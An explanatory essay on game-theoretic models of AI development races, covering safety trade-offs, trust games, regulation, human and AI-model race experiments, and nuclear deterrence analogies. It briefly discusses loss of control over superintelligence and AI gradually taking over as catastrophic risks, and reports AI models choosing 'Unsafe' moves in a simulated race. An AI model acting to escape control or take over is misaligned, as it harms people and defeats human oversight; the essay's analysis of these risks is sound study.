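Real competitors run many dangerous tests before anyone wins, so a loser can cause an accident too. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of both states' precautions, with weight γ (gamma) on the winner's. In the 2013 model γ is 1, so only the winner's precautions count.

The change is easiest to calculate when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and luck plays no part. Lowering safety by ε still brings an expected gain of εes/μ. But if the state wins, its cut now lowers the chance of a safe outcome by only γε. If it loses, the cut lowers the rival's chance of success by (1 − γ)ε, and the state values that success at 1 − e. The equilibrium level of safety becomes μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e). With e = 1, μ = 2 and γ = 1, safety is 1, as before. If both states' precautions count equally, γ is one-half,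 so safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises from zero to 50 percent.

Safety has become a public good, so each state leaves part of the work to the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same effect in simulations of races with open knowledge. The 2013 model may therefore understate the risk in any field where a trailing laboratory can still cause a catastrophe.

### How bad a disaster is

The highest figures in the table come from setting e at 1. This is an extreme assumption for an existential risk, because it means that a team considers human extinction no worse than a rival's safe success. A more reasonable team might consider a disaster ten times as bad as a rival's victory, measuring both against its own victory, which would give it an enmity of 0.1. For two such teams with μ = 2, the risk is zero if they know nothing, 10 percent if each knows its own capability, and 5 percent if both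 know everything.

Another limitation of the model is that somebody always builds the technology, whatever the value of e. A team that fears disaster can add precautions, but it cannot stop the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a moratorium among the choices and allows the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning.

The model also has only one prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of AI development assume a winner-takes-all race, although companies may also share profits or safety tests. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait, because going second lets a firm learn from its rival's experiment.

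### When safer technology leads to more racing

Precautions in the 2013 model slow a team down without improving its product. In practice, some also improve the product, and a team would take those whatever its rivals did. Within the model, making the other precautions slow teams down less reduces the danger. Halving the points a team loses by taking precautions has the same effect as doubling μ. For five teams with e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

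That certainty disappears when teams can choose what to release and when. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period they can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. The payoffs are 0 for victory, −e for defeat and −1 for disaster, each 1 lower than on the 2013 scale.

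In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each use of the weaker version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a chance above about 20 percent, both states can hold back while one is behind and use the weaker version if they draw level. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent. Two states that are level will switch to it from the weaker version, raising the chance of disaster with each use from 5 to 16 percent. Economists call this risk compensation. Further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk, because the states already use the most powerful version and can't switch to a more powerful one. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then more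 likely to be using the most powerful version already.

This does not mean that safety research is generally harmful. The example involves a narrow range of risks, and the improvement backfires because it is large enough to change the states' behaviour but too small to make the bolder choice safe. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back partial results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a weaker version safe enough to replace the powerful one. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that faster progress in safety makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, though even very fast progress did not rule out an equilibrium in which both firms race.

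Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the 2013 model about close races. In that model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger is greatest when all are equally capable. But if states can wait, a state that is behind and hates its rival may gamble on a technology it barely understands, provided the gamble has a fair chance of success. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human players.

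### When rules against risk-taking help

If a race lowers safety, the obvious remedy is to punish unsafe work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, tested this in a race over many rounds, with developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. (Here s is speed, not safety.)

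In a short race where the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way, two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they earn it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both developers are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk p must be above 33 percent.

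Safe work does not spread until the risk is much higher. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer expects one-quarter of the prize, because it gets half if the rival is safe and nothing if the rival is unsafe. An unsafe developer expects three-quarters, and again wins it s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe work therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which for s = 1.5 requires a risk above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe work spreads even though it leaves all the developers worse off, so a rule against it would help them. Adding more developers widens this range.

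Han and colleagues argue that outside this range, a rule is either unnecessary or harmful. Below 33 percent, it would slow work that developers are right to hurry. In long races, developers can even be too cautious about small risks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes penalising only developers who break a promise to be safe, which leaves the others free to take worthwhile risks.

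These conclusions depend on who bears the loss. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average earnings. In one version of their model, a setback harms only the developer who suffers it, and in another it also harms the others in the race. Speed may be worth a 30 percent chance of losing an investment. But if a setback could kill people outside the race, 33 percent would be far too high a threshold for regulation.

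## When racing is in a rival's interest and when it is not

Real governments and companies can choose to stop racing, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model. Researchers who have modelled that choice disagree about what rivals would do if they understood the danger. Some think each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, while others think the fear of losing would keep both racing, however terrible the catastrophe could be.

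### A choice between racing and pausing

An invented example shows where this disagreement comes from. Two equally capable states, A and B, can each race to build a powerful technology or pause and build it later with full precautions. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If either state races, there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that hits both. A state that races alone is certain to build it first. If both race or both pause, each is equally likely to win. The table gives A's result first.

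| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C, 0.425 − 0.15C |

If B races, A always does better by racing too. If B pauses, A does better by racing only when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, that is, when C is below about 2.33. Below that level the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1, for example, both race and each gets 0.275, although each would get 0.5 if both paused.

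When C is 10, a lone racer gets −0.65, so A would rather pause if it expects B to pause. But if B races, A gets −1.075 by racing and −1.5 by pausing. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both states prefer mutual pausing.

A needs less trust in B as C rises. By pausing, A gains 0.15C − 0.35 if B also pauses and loses 0.425 if B races. A should therefore pause if it thinks the probability of B pausing is above 0.425/(0.075 + 0.15C). This threshold is 81 percent when C is 3, 27 percent when C is 10 and 3 percent when C is 100.

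The probability of a catastrophe matters as much as its size. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the trust game would begin only when C was above 9. With a 1 percent risk, C would have to be above 49.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch from one game to the other. It models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. If either country speeds up, both bear a fixed expected cost. Suppose that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second. Speeding up alone then gains the country 3 before the shared cost, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if that cost is below 3 and a trust game if it is above. *Equilibrium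 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that adding existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies this reasoning to the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that mutual restraint could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That would be true only if doom were no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of doom is enough to make the race a trust game, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

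### Why a greater danger may not slow a race

C affects A's choice only if B pauses. If B races, A faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe whatever it does, because the danger is the same whoever wins. Racing then gives A a share of the chance of winning, worth 0.425, without adding to the risk, so A does better to race whether C is 1 or a million.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on this cancellation. The first player to deploy AGI pays an investment I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets its full value V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the results are:

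- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss, so leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. If π is 0.85, I is 0.1 and D is 10, a player prefers leading to following when V is above 0.12, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 1.88. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players in it deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed it. If D rises to 100, the top of the region rises to 17.8 but the bottom stays at 0.12, so a worse catastrophe makes racing irrational over a wider range of V without making players less willing to race.

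Tan infers that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would not stop the race by itself. It would convince both players that D was larger, and D does not affect their choice.

This conclusion depends on the rival racing in any case. Tan says so when comparing the model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race begins. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default. In the model, π also rises with time spent on safety research, so two players would be safer if both waited. But the suicide region comes from comparing leading with following at the same moment, which leaves out the possibility that both wait.

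A race can slow down after it starts if the players' choices affect the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, which reduces the danger to both. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either can be. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, even though each firm cares only about its own profits.

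The invented example changes in a similar way if a second racer adds to the risk. Suppose each racer adds 15 percentage points, so that two racers create a 30 percent risk. If B races, A gets 0.35 − 0.3C by racing and −0.15C by pausing. A therefore gains 0.35 − 0.15C by racing rather than pausing, the same as when B pauses. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when C is below the old threshold of 2.33. Above it, pausing is best for A whatever B does, so A no longer needs to trust B.

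If the second racer adds only 5 points, the trust game runs from 2.33 to 8, and the value must exceed 8 for pausing to be best whatever the rival does. The LessWrong author raises the same possibility in the comments, that a loser's uncontrolled AI can still cause doom. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this shared danger leads states that always race to take fewer precautions. When states can stop, it also gives them a stronger reason to do so.

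### What a mutual pause is worth

A mutual pause is worth 0.5 in the example because each state still wants to win and has an even chance of doing so later. A state that wants only to be safe might value a pause more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this assumption in replying to people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

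Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the rival can steal the research instead, the leader's advantage disappears.
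- **Loss of control.** Only a very sudden leap in ability would give one state such a large lead, and a sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower their own country's institutions.

They conclude that the race is a trust game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will, so even very imperfect checks on compliance could be enough.

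Much of the argument depends on the motive of survival. Suppose a mutual pause is worth 1 in the invented example, as much as winning. If racing carries any risk at all, a state whose rival pauses then does better to pause too, however small C is, and the trust game begins. But the states may still need a lot of trust. Katzke and Futerman count being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, which makes C zero. With a 15 percent risk, A would then have to be 74 percent sure that B would pause for pausing to be in its interest. Katzke and Futerman's confidence in imperfect checks therefore depends on racing being much more dangerous than that.

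Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would still race. Suppose the United States considers losing control of its own superintelligence and China building one equally bad. If it sees a 10 percent chance of the first if it races and a 20 percent chance of the second if it holds back, it will race. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. The physicist Arthur Compton thought the possibility of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was worse than defeat: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than run that risk. Katzke and Futerman do not think leaders have to share Compton's view to cooperate.

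It does require them to value security more than supremacy, and some may not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". For a leader who believes this, a mutual pause is worth much less than victory, and the size of C matters again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this belief, arguing that a country that built AGI safely would still face catastrophic risks from misuse and from AI gradually taking over, so it could not use its advantage freely without endangering itself.

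### When a careful state can still win

The invented example takes its 15 percent risk from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026), but in the paper's model, unlike in the example, a state that pauses alone still has a chance of winning. In that model, there is no catastrophe if the careful state wins, so pausing reduces the danger even when the rival races.

Two further quantities matter in their model. One is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser of a safe race gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner. The other is uncertainty, which gives a slower state more chance of an upset. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins and it only makes the winner harder to predict. Their formulas give these results for two equally capable states:

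| Chance that a careful state beats a racer | Winner's advantage | Both race if C is | Trust game if C is | Both pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | below 2.3 | above 2.3 | never |
| 18% | 1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 32% | 1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 18% | 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The top row is the invented example. In the second row, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18 percent chance of winning, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12.3 percent. That reduction outweighs the lost chance of victory when C is above 8.9.

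Roussel and colleagues call the three outcomes "preemption", "trust" and "safe harmony". A fourth, "subversion", can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, the winner takes everything, C is 2 and uncertainty is the same as in the second row. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. Because the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. This raises its expected result from 0.12 to 0.21, so it races alone.

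The three papers make different assumptions about where the states start and what they want:

| | Tan | Katzke and Futerman | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Both are already racing | Both are still deciding | Both are still deciding |
| **Main aim** | To win | To survive | To win without a catastrophe |
| **Best reply to a rival that races** | Race | Race | Race, unless C is high |
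| **Best reply to a rival that pauses** | Left out of the main result | Pause | Pause, if C is high enough |

Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman about what a state should do if its rival is racing, but they disagree about whether a state should take for granted that its rival is racing. Tan's pessimism comes from assuming that nothing one player does will persuade the other to stop. It does not come from a lower estimate of the harm, since the result holds for a catastrophe of any size.

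### Leaders who disagree about the risk

These calculations are simplest when both states agree on the risk. Suppose C is 10 and A puts the risk of racing at 15 percent, but B's leaders put it at 2 percent. B expects 0.78 from racing alone and 0.5 from a mutual pause, so it will race. If A knows this, it will race too. A mutual pause could last only if B thought the risk was above about 4.5 percent.

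Such differences are likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and note that rivals cannot count AI capabilities as they can planes or missiles. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, citing new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show how much risk a president would accept to win.

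Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if each side thinks the other is more careless. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it gains an extra 1 from winning the race when D is 10, and an extra 10 when D is 100. Both players can believe that their own system is safer, although they cannot both be right.

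### Domestic politics

A leader's interests can also differ from the state's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may favour policies that bring benefits sooner than a moratorium would. If racing brought a leader political support worth 0.3 on the scale of the invented example, the prisoner's dilemma would last until C reached 4.33 instead of 2.33.

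Katzke and Futerman count concentration of power as a danger to the state, but it might also tempt the people who would hold that power. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that leaders might race in the hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save them. None of these models separates leaders' potential gains from their citizens' potential losses.

### Trust near the finish

In a trust game, each side needs assurance that the other is holding back. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be "extremely unstable", because a country that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. Ash added that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to punish an attack, but a country that has paused its AI programme has nothing ready to respond with if a rival secretly builds a working system. Both sides therefore need assurance before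 either finishes, which makes verification more important than punishment.

Restraint is easier to establish while AGI still seems distant. In a repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries gain something from ordinary AI progress in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose speeding up would bring a country a benefit of 3 in the final race and a loss of 1 from shared risk. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint can last if a country gains at least 0.22 more per round by being careful than by speeding up while others are careful. If the chance is 50 percent, it must gain at least 2 more.

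Tan expects monitoring to follow the same pattern. Early on, proof that a rival is years from success would let the leader take its time. Near the end, a lagging state would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. In the earlier example, with D at 10, the runner-up would have to receive about 48 percent of them to keep both players from deploying too early. As an alternative, Tan proposes making developers forfeit a deposit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To correct the incentives fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this for an existential risk, though a smaller deposit would still help.

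## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

The race models assume that competitors work out their best move and make it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to race each other. The results did not support either of their main preregistered hypotheses, that players would be more careful when the risk was higher and that players' attitudes to risk would affect how often they took risks. When they explored the data afterwards, they found that players tended to respond to a rival's unsafe move with an unsafe move of their own.

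### A race for two pounds

Players met online in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. They also earned points in each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

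Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

The table gives a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds.

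| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the race is not a trap. At 60 and 90 percent, the reckless pair does much worse. But in all three groups a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a careful rival, and one such choice in nine rounds carries only one-ninth of the maximum risk. A player who saw this had almost as much reason to try it at 90 percent as at 10.

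### The predictions that failed

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han count 172 pairs, six of which had usable data for only one player.

Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but that choice did not predict how they raced.

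The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after players did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that allowed for nationality, age, sex, taste for risk and the effect of paired players on each other. A very low risk may have made people more reckless, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

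### Copying a rival

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so on the previous move. In the two fullest regressions, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) by about 1.9 and 1.8, based on log-odds coefficients of 0.64 and 0.61. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 percent.

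Those figures apply to a player whose own last move was Safe. Simpler regressions, which assume the effect is the same whatever the player did last, give estimates of 2.3 or 2.4.

The researchers looked for this association after their hypotheses had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect because each move depends on all the moves before it. In the regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by a smaller factor, about 1.3 (p = 0.057, just short of the usual standard for significance). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into a careful or reckless pattern early on.

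The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 0.74 in one regression. If position made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large 4.8 percent of the time (a p-value of 0.048). When the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the regression, the p-value rose to 0.113. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate links being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play.

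### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same two-player game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

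Most of the models were closer to one extreme than people were on average. But some people nearly always chose Safe and others nearly always chose Unsafe, while most models kept to a narrow range. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of people's and models' play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

The AI models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. A theoretical model of the game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, predicts a similar drop in Unsafe play, from 99 percent to 2 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. When the team used the state of the race to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted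 for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with group size, so these races cannot isolate its effect.

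These results may not reveal much about a model's attitude to safety. Pham and colleagues gave some models a sentence describing how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, by contrast, average Unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent whichever gamble they had picked before the race.

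A model may also play without understanding the game. The team tested a small model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven may well do better on the same tests, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves does not prove that a model understands the game.

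### Risk-taking in other contests

The race experiment with people always had two players and one prize, so it cannot show how the players would have behaved with less competition. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) varied the level of competition in *No guts, no glory*. They gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points in each of fifteen rounds and let them bet any amount on a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. Whoever ended the round with the most points won cash, and the others won nothing.

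Betting zero was always the best strategy. A student who bet less than each of three rivals would win if all three lost their lotteries, which had a 51 percent chance of happening (0.8³). Yet students with one rival bet 18 points on average, and those with three rivals bet 37. When students with three rivals also learned each round's winning score, their average bet rose to about 51 points.

This is better evidence than either race experiment that competition itself makes people reckless, because the best choice stayed the same while the competition changed. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspected that people simply associate winning with taking risks. However, some students may not have worked out the game. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent bet zero in the early rounds, but just over 30 percent did by the last round.

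Other studies give more support to the idea that people take more risks when they are behind, though only up to a point. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can see how much risk they take. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 competitors at Olympic Games and at world and European championships. An athlete in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Further down the ranking the announcements fell again, and athletes below seventeenth place took no more risk than the leader. The athletes most inclined to take risks were those who still had a realistic chance of catching up.

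These were professionals competing for large rewards, which makes it less likely that such behaviour is limited to students playing for small sums. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, similarly found in experiments with 657 finance professionals that those performing badly took more risks when ranked against others, whereas 432 students responded only to tournament prizes.

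*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) showed in a two-person contest that risk-taking depends on whether the players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together, as well as on how far behind a player is. When the gambles do tend to succeed or fail together, a leader can protect its lead by taking the same gamble as its rival. Otherwise, the leader's gamble could fail while the rival's succeeds.

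Companies and governments may behave differently from individuals because they have committees, rules and shareholders. Cullen (2025) reports a field experiment with about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey. Most underestimated how many of their competitors already used robots and AI. Firms that learned the true figures planned to use more robots, but the information had no significant effect on their use of AI. News about rivals can therefore change a firm's plans, but the experiment did not test whether it leads firms to cut safety tests.

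### Who bears the loss

A more basic limitation of the race experiments as evidence about existential risk is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results show how willing people are to gamble with their own money under pressure from a rival, but not whether they would endanger anyone else. The sums were also small. A setback cost a winner a little over £2, and no player could earn more than £5 in bonuses from the whole session.

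If players shared the loss, they could become more reckless or more careful. In the experiment, a player who fell behind was safe from setbacks and kept the few points they had earned. A shared catastrophe would remove that protection, which is why Tan expects a race to continue however large the shared loss is. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the rival always chooses Unsafe, and a single draw decides whether both players lose everything. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe would earn 0.5 points on average, compared with 5.4 under the actual rules. Always choosing Unsafe would earn an average of 6.8 under either set of rules, so matching the rival would gain a player 6.3 points if the loss were shared, compared with 1.4 under the actual rules. But this counts only the player's own earnings, and someone who would risk £2 of their own money might hesitate to risk a stranger's.

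*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021) reports an experiment in which two players earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could then pay to strike, which destroyed almost all of the other's ability to earn and any ability to strike back. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, and a balance of power helped to keep the peace. However, the attacker in this game causes harm deliberately and escapes it, whereas a developer who cuts safety tests does not want an accident and may die in it. In experiments modelled on climate change, a whole group can lose its money if its members contribute too little to prevent a disaster, but nobody wins a prize for getting ahead. None of these designs combines a prize for speed with an accident that ruins everyone, as the race models do.

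## Nuclear first strikes and damage to a shared climate

The technologies behind nuclear war and climate change already exist, so neither danger depends on a race to invent something new. Governments have known about both for decades. Trust between governments would do much more to prevent nuclear war than to limit climate change. A government that was sure no rival would attack it would have little reason to strike first, but a country would still gain by burning coal even if it was sure every other country had stopped.

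### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself out of fear often frightens its neighbours into arming too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained that this is hard to avoid because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

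When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to capturing Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was partly right, because Germany did intend to use its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how their own navy threatened German colonies and trade.

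Fear can also stop governments from noticing that restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum recommended building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did. As Jervis noted, it left out the possibility that neither would build, which would have saved both countries the money.

### How fear alone can start a war

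In a chapter that began as a 1958 paper, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how far such fear can go. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Since both sides like peace best, this is a trust game. Now suppose the other side might attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If the chance of that is 20 percent, holding back is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it is 60 percent, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2. Attacking becomes the better choice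 when the chance is above 50 percent or, more generally, above 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack.

Between rational players who know the odds, each side's fear of the other's fear does not keep raising the chance of war, contrary to what Schelling had expected. If both sides' chances of attacking by mistake are below the threshold, both hold back. If one side's chance is above it, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, attacks too. One unreliable government can therefore cause a war even when both governments prefer peace.

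The spiral does appear if fear makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. Schelling found the same effect in attack warning systems. Officers may miss a real attack if they demand strong evidence before responding, but if they accept weak evidence, they may mistake a flock of seagulls for bombers and start a war.

Suppose that states A and B each have a 4 percent chance of deliberately attacking the other. A state loses 100 in any nuclear war, and another 50 if the attack catches it unprepared. A relaxed warning system misses every attack, while a sensitive one detects every attack but has a 1.5 percent chance of starting a war through a false alarm. The table gives A's expected loss from B's attacks and from its own false alarms.

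| | B's system is relaxed | B's system is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **A's system is relaxed** | 6 | 8.25 |
| **A's system is sensitive** | 5.5 | 7 |

A does better with a sensitive system whatever B does, and gains more from it when B has one too, because B is then more dangerous. The same is true for B, so both choose sensitive systems. Each then loses 7 instead of 6, and the chance of war rises from about 8 to 11 percent.

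Schelling concluded that two equally trustworthy sides might be better off without warning systems if they valued peace more than a surprise attack. But an agreement to relax them would be hard to enforce, because even inspectors who can count radar stations cannot observe how long an officer will wait to be sure an attack is real.

### Making a first strike pointless

A state has much less reason to strike first if its rival can still retaliate afterwards. Strategists call weapons that would survive an attack a second-strike force. Bostrom reports that strategists widely believe both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike force by the mid-1960s, and that missile submarines helped most because nobody could expect to find and sink them all at once. Before then, American war plans had put much more emphasis on hitting Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis.

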